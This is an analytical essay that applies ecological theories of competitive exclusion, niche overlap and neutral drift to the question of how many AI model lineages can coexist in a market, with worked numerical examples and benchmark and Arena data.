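With two limiting resources, two species can coexist if each is limited by a different one and consumes relatively more of the resource that limits it. Tilman tested this in the 1970s with 76 long experiments on *Asterionella* and another diatom, *Cyclotella*. *Asterionella* won when phosphate limited both species, *Cyclotella* won when silicate limited both, and the two coexisted when each was limited by a different nutrient. The ratio of nutrients supplied therefore determines the outcome. Brauer, Stomp and Huisman (2012) note that controlled experiments with bacteria, phytoplankton, zooplankton and land plants have tested this idea extensively.

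For AI, the two resources might be chips and the time of experts who write and check trusted training data. Suppose each instance of lineage X needs two chips and one hour of expert time a week, and each instance of lineage Y needs one chip and two hours. If 1,200 chips and 1,200 hours are available, both are fully in use when

2X + Y = 1,200 and X + 2Y = 1,200

which gives 400 instances of each lineage.

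Prices make this balance stable. Suppose every instance earns $600 a week. If X is common and Y is rare, chips become expensive and expert time cheap, perhaps $250 a chip and $100 an hour. An instance of X then costs $600 a week and breaks even, while an instance of Y costs $450 and makes a profit, so Y grows. The opposite happens when Y is common. Prices settle at $200 a chip and $200 an hour, where both lineages break even.

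Which lineage displaces the other depends on the supply of chips and expert time. With 1,200 chips, X displaces Y if fewer than 600 hours of expert time are available, and Y displaces X if more than 2,400 hours are available.

What the lineages consume also matters. Suppose X is mainly short of chips and Y is mainly short of expert time, but X's owner buys up large amounts of expert time to keep it from Y, while Y's owner hoards chips. Each lineage, when common, would then deprive the other of what it most needs, and the one that started ahead would probably win.

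Some things that developers find scarce do not count as a second resource. A data set does not run out when a rival trains on it, so data limits growth in this sense only if the supply is exclusive or somebody has to keep producing more. Permission to operate in a country is a limiting resource if the government issues a fixed number of licenses, but not if any lineage that meets a standard can enter, because one lineage's entry then takes nothing from another. If developers can buy as much expert time as they like at a constant price, expert time is another cost in the break-even price rather than a separate resource, and the cheapest lineage again displaces the others.

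### How many competitors can coexist?

At a steady state, lineages cannot outnumber the factors that limit them, except by coincidence. Each surviving lineage must exactly break even, which gives one equation per lineage. The unknowns are the levels or prices of the limiting factors. With more equations than unknowns, there is generally no solution.

A third lineage in the last example would have to break even with chips at $200 and expert time at $200 an hour. If each of its instances needed 1.6 chips and 1.6 hours, it would cost $640 a week and fail. If each needed 1.4 of each, it would cost $560, grow and displace at least one of the others. All three could persist only if the third needed exactly 1.5 of each.

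The limit is weaker than it sounds, because one resource may contain several limiting factors. Burson and colleagues (2019) found that phytoplankton species could coexist stably on one limiting nutrient by using different parts of the light spectrum. Demand for AI may also consist of many separate demands, and nobody knows how many.

The limit also applies only to steady states. The mathematical ecologists Robert Armstrong and Richard McGehee showed in 1980 that more species than resources can coexist indefinitely, as long as their populations keep fluctuating.

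### Vallier's strategic replicators

Vallier (2025), in *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, applies similar mathematics to AI. His "strategic replicators" are lineages that have goals and a budget, decide how many instances to run, and gain or lose capacity according to their return on compute. Vallier assumes that resources are rival (one lineage's use leaves less for the others), that lineages that perform better grow faster, and that new types appear rarely.

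Each lineage chooses a portfolio of agent types, such as expensive planners and cheap executors. Each type has a return, a cost and a load on shared capacity, and the lineage maximizes its total return within its budget and its share of capacity. This is a linear optimization problem with two constraints, so the best portfolio generally needs at most two types. With any number of constraints, it generally needs no more types than there are binding constraints.

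This resembles the ecological limit, but it applies to the roles within one lineage's portfolio and doesn't limit the number of lineages. A hundred lineages could each run the same mix of planners and executors.

Vallier's numerical example does not produce the mixture he describes. His planner has a return of 8, a cost of 5 and a load of 4, and his executor has a value of 1 for each. The planner returns more per unit of cost and per unit of load, so planners alone are always best if fractions are allowed. With a capacity of 3, his mixture of two-thirds of a planner and a third of an executor returns 5.67, while three-quarters of a planner returns 6. The example works if the executor's cost is 0.5. With a budget of 7 and a capacity of 8, one planner and four executors then return 12, while planners alone return 11.2.

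Vallier also proves that when lineages compete, a lineage's share falls toward zero if its return is lower than that of some fixed mixture of its rivals, whatever the current shares. This is competitive exclusion, and the proof uses the same compounding ratio as Hardin's bank. But the result doesn't settle what happens if each of two lineages does better when it is rare, because then neither always has the lower return.

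Vallier also argues that selection generally leaves no more utility functions (sets of goals) than there are binding constraints. If the only constraint is that shares add up to one, a single type should survive. But more than one can survive when fitness depends on shares. For example, if two types each have a fitness of 1 minus their own share, the rarer one grows faster until each has half. So the theory gives no general reason to expect only a few lineages, or only a few kinds of goals.

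### Do the assumptions hold for AI?

Near-free copying makes exclusion faster. Vallier assumes that operators can start and stop instances at almost no marginal cost. A lineage with a 1 percent advantage per generation takes about 460 generations to go from an equal share to a 99 to 1 lead. That is 15 months if a lineage can adjust its population every day, but 115 years if each generation takes three months, the shortest training and deployment cycle in Lo and Zhao's model. Copying doesn't create chips, though, so it helps a lineage reach its steady state sooner but doesn't lower its break-even price.

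Capacity limits can protect expensive lineages. Suppose the $1.50 lineage from the earlier example has enough chips for only 40 percent of demand, and the $1.60 lineage has enough for 35 percent. If buyers will still pay $2.00 for the remaining 25 percent, the price rises to that level and all three survive. The two cheaper lineages now earn 50 and 40 cents a unit above their break-even prices. The $2.00 lineage is safe only as long as its rivals cannot use that money to get more chips.

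A shortage of chips can also change which lineage is cheapest, as temperature did for the diatoms. Suppose one lineage needs half a chip-hour for each unit of work and has other costs of $0.40, while a second needs a fifth of a chip-hour and has other costs of $1.10. At $2 a chip-hour, the first breaks even at $1.40 per unit and the second at $1.50. At $3, the first breaks even at $1.90 and the second at $1.70. If the lineages bid for the same scarce chips, the one that needs less chip time may win even though it was more expensive when chips were plentiful.

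Switching costs mostly delay exclusion. A company that buys 1,000 units a month would save $100 a month by moving from a lineage that charges $1.60 a unit to one that charges $1.50. If rebuilding its software costs $5,000, the move takes more than four years to pay off, and the company will probably stay. New customers have no software to rebuild, so switching costs don't keep them from choosing the cheaper lineage. If the $1.60 lineage attracts no new customers and 2 percent of its existing ones leave the market each month, it loses half of them in about three years.

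Customers may also never compare prices, because one lineage comes with their phone or office software. Huisman and colleagues (1999) predict a similar effect in phytoplankton. In well-mixed water, the species that can survive on the least light should dominate, but in poorly mixed water, a species better placed to get light can displace it. Likewise, a lineage that comes with products customers already use can beat a cheaper one that few of them encounter.

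In a young market, demand may also grow faster than supply. Every lineage can then expand, as both species did during the first five days in Gause's tubes, and a high break-even price does little harm until growth slows.

Subsidies are the most serious problem for the prediction. If the market price is $1.50 and the $1.60 lineage sells 10 million units a day, its owner loses $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. A large company or a government could afford that for a long time. With a subsidy of 20 cents a unit, the lineage would break even at $1.40 and could displace the more efficient $1.50 lineage.

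## How different must lineages be to coexist?

A weaker lineage can survive alongside a stronger one if the two compete for partly different customers or resources. The larger the gap in strength, the more their niches have to differ. Chesson divides the mechanisms that help species coexist into two kinds. Equalizing mechanisms make competitors more evenly matched. Stabilizing mechanisms make each competitor limit its own growth more than it limits its rivals' growth, which gives it an advantage when it is rare.

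Among AI lineages, distillation is equalizing because it lets a weaker lineage catch up. Specialization can be stabilizing. Equalizing mechanisms alone only slow exclusion, but they reduce the gap that stabilizing mechanisms must overcome.

### Niche overlap and the fitness ratio

The Lotka–Volterra equations describe two competitors with populations N1 and N2:

(1/N1) dN1/dt = r1 (1 − α11N1 − α12N2)

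(1/N2) dN2/dt = r2 (1 − α21N1 − α22N2)

Here r1 and r2 are the growth rates when both populations are tiny. The coefficient α12 measures how much each instance of lineage 2 slows the growth of lineage 1, and α21 measures the reverse. α11 and α22 measure how much each lineage slows its own growth.

Suppose lineage 2 is the only lineage in the market. It stops growing when α22N2 = 1, at a population of 1/α22. A few instances of lineage 1 that enter this market grow at the rate r1(1 − α12/α22), which is positive if α12 is smaller than α22. By the same reasoning, a few instances of lineage 2 can grow in a market that has only lineage 1 if α21 is smaller than α11.

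Ecologists often rewrite these two conditions in terms of niche overlap, ρ, and the fitness ratio, κ1/κ2:

ρ = √(α12α21 / α11α22)

κ1/κ2 = √(α21α22 / α11α12)

Multiplying the two gives α21/α11, and dividing the first by the second gives α12/α22. Both results must be below 1, so the lineages coexist if

ρ < κ1/κ2 < 1/ρ

Despite its name, κ is not a growth rate. Two coexisting lineages both have a growth rate of zero at their steady state, even if one has a much higher κ and a much larger population.

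In the two cases below, α11 and α22 are both 1, and each lineage would grow by 5 percent a week in an empty market.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of lineage 2 on lineage 1 (α12) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Effect of lineage 1 on lineage 2 (α21) | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Fitness ratio | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Niche overlap | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Largest fitness ratio that allows coexistence | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| Weekly growth of lineage 1 when rare | +2% | +1% |
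| Weekly growth of lineage 2 when rare | +0.5% | −1% |
| Final shares | 80% and 20% | 100% and 0% |

Lineage 1 has the same advantage in both cases, but lineage 2 survives only in the first, where the niches overlap less. With an overlap of 0.98, lineage 2 could survive only if its fitness were within about 2 percent of lineage 1's. If overlap exceeds 1 and the lineages are evenly matched, each limits the other's growth more than its own, and the one with a large enough head start wins.

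Overlap can also be calculated from what competitors consume. Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, does this for animals that share several foods. If the foods are equally valuable, abundant and quick to renew, the overlap is the cosine similarity of the two diets. Suppose lineage A wins programmers at a rate of 3 and translators at a rate of 1, while B does the opposite. Their overlap is

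(3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (3² + 1²) = 0.6

so they can coexist up to a fitness ratio of 1.67. If each raises its weaker rate from 1 to 2, the overlap rises to 12/13, or 0.92, and the limit falls to 1.08. Doubling B's rates for both groups would leave the overlap unchanged but make B fitter.

### Removing niche differences from a plant community

Levine and HilleRisLambers (2009), in *The importance of niches for the maintenance of species diversity*, tested whether niche differences maintain diversity by sowing plots with equal weights of seed from ten annual plants that grow in California. To remove the effects of these differences in some plots, they measured each species' vital rates, such as germination and seed production. They used these rates to calculate how fast each species would grow if all plants limited their own species and others equally, and sowed the next generation in the resulting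 proportions. In the control plots, they sowed the mixture that the plants had produced.

After two generations, a standard index of diversity was over 50 percent higher in the control plots. The researchers projected that without niche differences, one species would make up 99.9 percent of the community in 15 years. They also simulated ten identical species 100,000 times and found that chance alone almost never reduced diversity as much as they had observed. In a separate experiment, species grew faster when they were rare, as stable coexistence requires.

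This is good evidence that niche differences can matter a great deal, although removing them relied on a model of how the plants compete. The experiment measured their combined effect, so it did not show which differences mattered.

Other studies have estimated overlap directly. *Chesson's coexistence theory* (Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump, 2018) describes a study of grasslands with an average overlap of 0.29 and an average fitness ratio of 1.5, well below the limit of about 3.4 for coexistence at that overlap. In a laboratory study of phytoplankton, overlap ranged from 0.65 to 1.1, and only about half the species were expected to coexist. A uniform laboratory environment may leave species less room to differ. Studies of Californian annuals also predicted that most pairs could not coexist, but they measured competition at only one time and place.

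### Criticisms of the framework

Equalizing and stabilizing mechanisms are hard to separate. Suppose lineage 2 in case 1 finds customers of its own, so that α21 falls from 0.9 to 0.6. This reduces both the overlap, from 0.73 to 0.60, and the fitness ratio, from 1.22 to 1. *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms* (Song, Barabás and Saavedra, 2019) finds that the two mechanisms are almost always linked in models that include the resources explicitly. The link can also make coexistence harder. A developer that moves into a small specialty might reduce overlap but lose so much revenue that its lineage becomes less likely to survive.

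Nearly identical species usually fail to coexist, although Chesson's framework can also seem to imply that they coexist easily because they are evenly matched and need little stabilization. Barabás and colleagues show that as the difference δ between two species shrinks, the weaker one's disadvantage typically shrinks in proportion to δ, but stabilization shrinks in proportion to δ². For instance, suppose the disadvantage is 0.2δ and stabilization is δ². Both species survive when δ is 0.5, because stabilization (0.25) exceeds the disadvantage (0.10), but the weaker species disappears when δ is 0.1, because stabilization (0.01) is then smaller than the disadvantage (0.02).

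The simple condition for coexistence also covers only two competitors. For example, a cheap, a mid-priced and a premium lineage might each have a self-limitation of 1. Neighbors in price limit each other by 0.6, while the cheap and premium lineages limit each other by only 0.1. The mid-priced lineage can coexist with either of the others alone. But if both of the others are established, each has a population of 0.91, and together they reduce the mid-priced lineage's growth by 0.6 × 1.82 = 1.09. Because this is more than 1, the mid-priced lineage shrinks, even though every lineage limits itself more than it limits any other.

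Barabás and colleagues add that stabilization and fitness differences only summarize growth rates when rare and contain no further information. On this view, directly measuring whether a rare lineage grows is more useful than making an elaborate estimate of overlap, at least where it can be measured.

### What could make an AI lineage limit itself?

Several differences between customers might cause a growing AI lineage to hold itself back more than its rivals:

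- Tasks. A lineage may be especially good at programming, for example, and grow more slowly once it has won most programmers.
- Price tiers. Some buyers will pay for the best answer, while others want a cheap and fast one. But a developer can serve both groups with one lineage, as Google does with its Pro and Flash versions of Gemini.
- Languages. A lineage trained on excellent Danish data might keep Danish customers even if a rival is better in English. This protects it only if the rival does not become equally good in Danish.
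- Legal regimes. Lineages might each meet the rules of a different country, perhaps because of where they store data. If every lineage can meet every country's rules, the rules don't separate their niches.
- Second suppliers. Some buyers want an alternative in case their main supplier fails or raises its prices.

The demand for second suppliers is unusual because it can stabilize a market even when the products are identical. Suppose half of all demand comes from buyers who give no supplier more than 70 percent of their business. One lineage can then win at most 50 + 35 = 85 percent of the market, however good it is, and the other 15 percent goes to its competitors. This keeps a place open for a second supplier but doesn't protect any particular lineage, and several may compete for that place until one is left. A cautious buyer might also get the same open-weight model from two hosting companies,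 which protects the buyer against an outage but doesn't add a second lineage.

*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that large companies want several suppliers. It cites a survey in which only 11 percent of enterprise teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from an existing vendor. It concludes that companies usually add AI developers without dropping the ones they already use. However, low rates of switching could reflect switching costs, which mostly delay exclusion rather than prevent it.

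### The general factor in benchmark scores

Specialization cannot protect many lineages if the same one is best at everything. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, suggest this is a serious possibility. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as math or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

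Researchers often summarize such correlations with principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. It would capture all of the variation if every test separated models in exactly the same way. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that it captured about half of the variation. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that it captured 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method and attributed 75 percent of the variation among 156 models to a single factor.

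In Chesson's terms, differences between models on a general factor are mostly differences in fitness. A model that scores higher on the factor does better at nearly every task, so its rivals have few tasks on which to survive. These are the worst conditions for coexistence, unless the leading models have similar scores on the factor.

But these figures exaggerate how alike current competitors are. Suppose one old model scores 25 on coding and 15 on translation, and another scores 15 and 25. Two new models score 85 and 75, and 75 and 85. The first component, the general factor, then captures 97 percent of the variation, even though the better coder in each generation is the worse translator. Buyers today choose between the two new models, and the general factor doesn't distinguish them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* similarly warns that models released years apart differ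 on almost any task.

When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. That is still high, so progress over time explains only part of the general factor. On a set of four benchmarks, the share was 92 percent among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64 percent among those from September 2024 onward. However, the 64 percent figure comes from only four models.

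Krakauer also found specialization beneath the general factor. After he removed the first component, scores on hard mathematics correlated positively with scores on hard science, and simple arithmetic with coding, while correlations between the two groups were mostly negative. The average correlation was −0.24, but removing a component that weights five benchmarks almost equally automatically produces an average of about −0.25, so this average is not evidence of specialization. The grouping of the tests is better evidence, though part of it changed from one period to the next.

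Epoch AI's second component may also reflect specialization. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks (work that takes many steps, such as operating a computer) but weak at vision and advanced math. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. The component was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents.

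The number of dimensions found also depends on the choice of tests. In *CogBattery* (2026), which gave models tasks from human psychology, the first component captured only 39 percent of the variation, and the analysis retained two dimensions. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors: comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), one component explained 75 percent of the variation across eight Danish tests. This suggests there are few separate niches within Danish, but it doesn't show whether the best model in Danish is also the best in English.

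The general factor is substantial evidence against a separate niche for every task. It is much weaker evidence against niches based on price, language, law or the wish for a second supplier, because most benchmarks don't measure these.

### Does generality remove niches or move them?

The answer depends partly on why the general factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possibilities that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability makes a model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want general models.

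Task niches are more likely to survive in the contingent world. A developer with a small budget could spend it all on one profession and beat a general model there, at least until a richer rival paid for the same improvement. In the deep world, the richer rival would improve at that profession without trying. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced math.

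In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) model developers who each divide their investment among capabilities to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. If all developers turn investment into capability in the same way, there is an equilibrium in which they make identical models. But they may specialize if their strengths differ enough. In one example, each of two developers is four times as productive as its rival at one capability, and each invests only in its own specialty. With the same investments, this would no longer be an equilibrium if each were less than twice as productive as its rival at its specialty.

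Developers with different strengths can still make similar products. In another example, two developers use very different production methods but end up with almost exactly proportional capabilities, because both respond to the same scoring system.

Raman and colleagues also examined data from OpenRouter and LM Arena, where people compare models' answers. Developers improved most in the categories where they lagged, but kept some of their relative strengths. The top of the rankings became more crowded, and usage spread across more developers. This looks like equalization without complete overlap, which is encouraging for coexistence, although customers may not choose the models that win comparisons.

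Even if all lineages became equally good at every task, buyers would still care about price, speed, reliability and legal terms. Niches would then be based on these priorities instead of on tasks, provided that buyers' priorities differed. If all buyers wanted only the lowest price, there would be no separate niches, and the lineage with the lowest break-even price would displace the rest. The new niches might also separate versions within a lineage rather than different lineages, since one developer can sell both a fast model and a cheap one.

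### Measuring competition between AI lineages

The best evidence would come from estimating the α coefficients themselves. Suppose 1,000 extra instances of lineage 1 reduce its own growth by 2 percentage points a week and lineage 2's by 1 point. Another 1,000 instances of lineage 2 reduce its own growth by 3 points and lineage 1's by 1.5. Then

ρ = √[(1 × 1.5) / (2 × 3)] = 0.5

The growth rates r1 and r2 cancel out of this formula, so four measured effects are enough to calculate overlap. The fitness ratio also requires r1 and r2, which are harder to observe because established lineages rarely operate in an empty market.

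Market data offer a rough substitute. Economists use diversion ratios, which measure where customers go when a product becomes more expensive or disappears. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, looked for similar shifts after three model releases on OpenRouter. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of potential rivals from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta did not obviously change. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without an obvious fall in use of comparable models. Fradkin also found that popular coding and chat apps each used several models.

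The Claude result is consistent with a lineage limiting itself more than it limited its rivals. It could also mean that existing customers found it easiest to move to the next version. Fradkin's data cover only three months and exclude direct use of services such as ChatGPT.

Rapid growth makes competition harder to detect. After the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, the share of OpenRouter traffic that went to closed models from the top four US labs fell from 64 to 23 percent, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Usage of those models still grew nearly fortyfold. It might have grown faster without rivals, so the increase doesn't show that rivals did them no harm. Developers also add capacity when they expect demand to rise, so competing lineages may grow together even if each slows the other's growth.

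Researchers therefore need changes in price or availability that demand didn't cause, such as outages, sudden export restrictions or randomly assigned discounts. An outage reveals customers' second choices within hours, but a lasting price change would be a better guide to long-term growth. Ideally, the data would cover each customer's spending on every lineage, including purchases made directly from developers.

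With enough estimates, researchers could count the niches. *The dimensionality of plant–plant competition* used measured interactions in 12 plant communities to estimate the number of dimensions along which species' niches differed, and found far fewer dimensions than species. In two detailed experiments, changes in the local environment altered the plants' competitive roles and increased the number of dimensions. Estimates for AI from a single country or a few calm months might therefore miss some niches.

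## Can nearly equal lineages persist by chance?

If two lineages are equally fit and have the same niche, drift (chance changes in their shares) could take anywhere from a few years to a million years to eliminate one, depending mainly on how many people or organizations choose between them independently.

### Hubbell's neutral theory

The ecologist Stephen Hubbell proposed in 2001 that chance might explain much of the diversity of tropical forests. In his neutral theory, every tree is equally likely to die or reproduce, whatever its species. When a tree dies, the offspring of a randomly chosen tree takes its place, so a species with 10 percent of the trees has a 10 percent chance of filling the gap. Each species' share of the forest changes at random, and species die out one by one. Diversity lasts only if new species arrive, by migration or evolution, about as often as old ones disappear.

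A market would work this way if each customer copied the current choice of another random customer and occasionally tried something new. Suppose N customers choose in each round (N here counts choices, not running instances), and a fraction μ of choices go to new lineages. The effective number of lineages settles at about 1 + 2Nμ. With 20 customers and 5 percent of choices going to new lineages, that is about 3. With a million customers, it is also about 3 if one choice in a million goes to a new lineage.

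Neutral theory is good at predicting how many species are common and how many are rare. Adler and colleagues note that its curves fit some communities better than those of niche theory, and that it also reproduces how the number of species grows with the area surveyed. But niche models can generate very similar curves, so a good fit is weak evidence about the cause. *Cross-scale neutral ecology and the maintenance of biodiversity* reports discrepancies between prediction and data even in these patterns, which are the theory's greatest success. Many trees also limit the establishment of their own species more than that of others, which shouldn't happen if species are interchangeable.

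The theory is also sensitive to small differences between species. According to *Asymmetry in Species Regional Dispersal Ability and the Neutral Theory*, slight differences in fecundity dramatically shorten the time for which species coexist. One defense, which *The Neutral—Niche Debate* traces to the economist Milton Friedman, is that scientists should judge a theory by its predictions, not its assumptions. This is reasonable for predicting how many rare species a forest has, but less helpful for predicting whether a particular AI lineage will survive, because a neutral market and a niche-structured one can look the same today and have very different futures.

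*Thirty Years of Forest Census at Barro Colorado* describes a more direct test, counting the new species that appear between censuses. The plot in Panama had 296 species in 1982, and without new arrivals neutral theory could not explain how they persist. The equivalent for AI would be to count the new lineages that win customers each year.

Adler and colleagues treat neutrality as a limiting case of ordinary coexistence theory, in which fitness is equal and niches overlap completely. On this view, researchers should measure the size of fitness differences and the strength of stabilization rather than ask whether a community is neutral or niche-structured.

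Chance can also eliminate a lineage that has its own niche, if there are few customers. Suppose stabilization holds a lineage near a 5 percent share. With 20 independent customers, the chance that none of them picks it in a given round is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, but with 1,000 it is effectively zero.

### How long chance takes to pick a winner

Under pure drift, a lineage's chance of eventually taking over equals its current share. A lineage with 30 percent of the market has an expected share of 30 percent in every later round. If no newcomers arrive, its share must eventually reach either 0 or 100 percent, so the expected share stays at 30 percent only if the lineage has a 30 percent chance of taking over.

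The standard haploid model of population genetics gives the time this takes. "Haploid" here means that each individual has one parent, just as each customer copies one earlier choice. If one of two lineages has a share p, the average number of rounds until either has the whole market is about

−2N [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

With equal starting shares, this comes to 2N ln 2 rounds, or about 1.4N. A takeover therefore takes about 28 rounds with 20 independent choices per round, and about 1.4 million rounds with a million. If customers choose once a year, one lineage will take over the smaller market within a generation or so, but both will probably remain in the larger one for longer than our species has existed. Takeover is faster when the starting shares are unequal. With 20 customers and shares of 90 and 10 percent, it takes about 13 rounds.

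The winner of such a contest would owe its position entirely to luck, although its owner might well credit the quality of the product.

### Counting independent decision-makers

The N in these formulas is the number of independent choices, which can be far smaller than the number of running instances. Suppose 20 cloud companies each run 50,000 instances, and each company picks one lineage for all of them. There are a million instances but only 20 choices per round, so a takeover takes about 28 rounds, not 1.4 million.

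When decision-makers differ in size, the formula for the effective number of lineages also gives the effective number of decision-makers. If one buyer accounts for 40 percent of demand and 600,000 people share the rest equally, the result is

1 / (0.4² + 600,000 × 0.000001²) ≈ 6

Shares in this market would fluctuate about as much as if six equal buyers made all the decisions. A phone maker that picks the default assistant for 100 million people might have a similar effect, at least on people who never change the default.

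Customers who read the same reviews don't choose independently either. If the choices of any two customers have a correlation of c, the effective number of decision-makers is

N / [1 + (N − 1)c]

With a million customers and a correlation of only 0.01, this is about 100. A takeover would then take around 140 rounds.

Something similar may happen with pedigree dogs. Newberry and Plotkin (2021), in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, simulated the popularity of breeds in the United States with a population of about 1.4 million dogs. To match the registration data, they set drift to the level expected from only 50,000 independent dogs.

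### When a small advantage beats chance

Now suppose that one lineage is slightly fitter, and that its odds against the other grow by a fraction s per round apart from chance. If the two start with equal shares, the fitter one takes over with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Ns))

| Advantage per round | 20 decision-makers | 1,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 73% | Over 99% |
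| 1% | 55% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

As a rule of thumb, selection outweighs drift once the better lineage's advantage per round, s, exceeds about 1/N, where N is the number of decision-makers. Below that, the better lineage has only a modest edge. With 20 decision-makers the threshold is 5 percent per round, so a worse product can easily win the market by chance. With a million, the threshold is 0.0001 percent.

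### How equal are the leading models?

The leading models are close in everyday chat. Arena (2026), formerly LM Arena, rates models using its users' votes between anonymous answers. On November 22, 2026, the top model was rated 1,527 and the tenth 1,501. On this scale, a model rated d points higher than another wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so the first would beat the tenth about 54 percent of the time. In Arena's software and IT category, the top two models were one point apart.

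The top ten chat models came from only three lineages: Google's Gemini, Meta's Muse and Anthropic's Claude. Gaps are wider in some kinds of work. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena results, put the best Claude model 55 points ahead of the best Gemini model in web development. In agent work, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 27 percent on Arena's measure of net improvement, against 18 percent for the best Gemini model and 14 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

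To compare these gaps with drift, suppose that a model's odds of winning a vote carry over fully to its odds of winning a customer. The advantage s is then the rating gap times ln(10)/400, or about 0.6 percent per point:

| Best models compared | Rating gap | Chance of winning a vote | Advantage per round | Decision-makers needed for selection to outweigh drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web development: Gemini over GPT | 3 | 50.4% | 1.7% | 58 |
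| Chat: Gemini over Muse | 15 | 52% | 9% | 12 |
| Chat: Gemini over Claude | 20 | 53% | 12% | 9 |
| Web development: Claude over Gemini | 55 | 58% | 32% | 3 |

Real customers are surely less responsive than this. If only a tenth of the preference carried over, the numbers in the last column would be ten times larger, but still tiny for a market in which millions of people choose for themselves. Drift might matter in a market of a few dozen governments or cloud platforms, but probably not among ordinary users, unless defaults and shared reviews determine most of their choices.

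Gemini leads in chat and Claude in web development, so two lineages that look about equal overall may persist because they have different strengths, which would be a niche difference rather than neutrality.

Fitness also depends on more than quality. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had chat ratings of 1,502 and 1,498, but Arena gives their median costs per task as $0.46 and about $0.01. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first for intelligence, with a score of 65 against a median of 40 for comparable models, and lists it as the most expensive of 73, at $26.54 per task. Some buyers will think the extra quality is worth the price, but it would be a coincidence if quality and cost balanced exactly for everyone.

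A statistical tie doesn't show that two lineages are equal either. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with error margins of several points. With a million independent customers, a difference too small for any benchmark to detect could decide the outcome. Open-weight lineages aren't tied with the leaders. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 their best models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or about four months.

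The leaders also keep changing places. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no later model has led for much more than three months. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the chat rankings with 1,507 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Eleven weeks later its rating was almost the same, but it had fallen to sixth place.

Random changes in which lineage leads can look like drift. Suppose two lineages have equal shares, and in each round a random one of them has a 4 percent advantage. Their shares then move by about one percentage point per round, as much as under drift with 2,500 decision-makers. They move further over time if each lead lasts several rounds. Drift weakens as the number of decision-makers grows, but these swings stay the same size because all the decision-makers respond to the same new release. In large markets, a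 changing lead is therefore a more plausible source of random-looking changes in share than drift.

### Telling drift from selection in adoption data

Archaeologists, linguists and others who study culture have long faced the same problem. People copy pottery styles, words and names from each other, and any of these may spread because it is better or because the people who happened to use it were copied more often.

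A snapshot of which variants are common usually can't show whether they became common by chance. Earlier studies of first names used only the distribution of names and could not rule out random copying. Newberry and Plotkin followed names over time, using 245 million births in the United States, and easily ruled it out. Names given to about 1 in 10,000 babies tended to grow by 1.4 percent a year, while names given to more than 1 in 100 declined by 1.6 percent. Under random copying, neither group would tend to grow or decline. Newberry and Plotkin found a similar pattern in France, Norway and the Netherlands.

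*Quantifying the dynamics of topical fluctuations in language* (2018) describes linguists' use of a similar approach, in which they apply tests from genetics to the changing frequencies of competing words and forms. The basic idea works for AI too. Under drift, a lineage's share changes by zero on average, with a standard deviation per round of

√[p(1 − p) / N]

Suppose a lineage's share rises from 30 to 36 percent in one round. With 1,000 independent customers, the standard deviation from chance alone is about 1.4 points, so drift is a very unlikely explanation. With 20 customers it is about 10 points, so the rise could easily be drift. Analysts therefore need to know how many customers choose independently, as well as how many tokens each lineage serves. A long run in one direction is also evidence against drift, because if rises and falls are equally likely, a lineage will gain share 12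 times in a row only about once in 4,000 attempts.

These tests can mislead in both directions. *Random copying in space* (2011) questions whether a poor fit to a simple neutral model implies selection, since the model's assumptions about who copies whom could also be wrong. People who copy mainly their neighbors or colleagues will produce different patterns from those the model predicts, even if no variant is better. Conversely, *Unbiased Cultural Transmission in Time-Averaged Archaeological Assemblages* (2012) points out that drift occurs in any finite population, with or without selection. Random fluctuations in market shares are therefore not evidence that the products are equally good.

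Novelty is probably the most serious complication for AI. Newberry and Plotkin found that the rarest dog breeds grew by 16 percent a year on average while the most common slowly declined. An advantage of being rare could explain this pattern, but they could also reproduce it, along with the booms and busts of particular breeds, by assuming that owners prefer newer breeds. AI model versions also start out rare, and new ones are usually better than old ones, so rare versions will seem to have an advantage even if rarity itself doesn't help them. To find out whether rarity helps, analysts would have to compare versions of the same age or follow whole lineages through several releases.

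## When does a lead grow until one lineage has everything?

If being common helps a lineage (positive frequency dependence), a small lead can grow until it is decisive. The lineage that starts ahead may then win even if it is worse.

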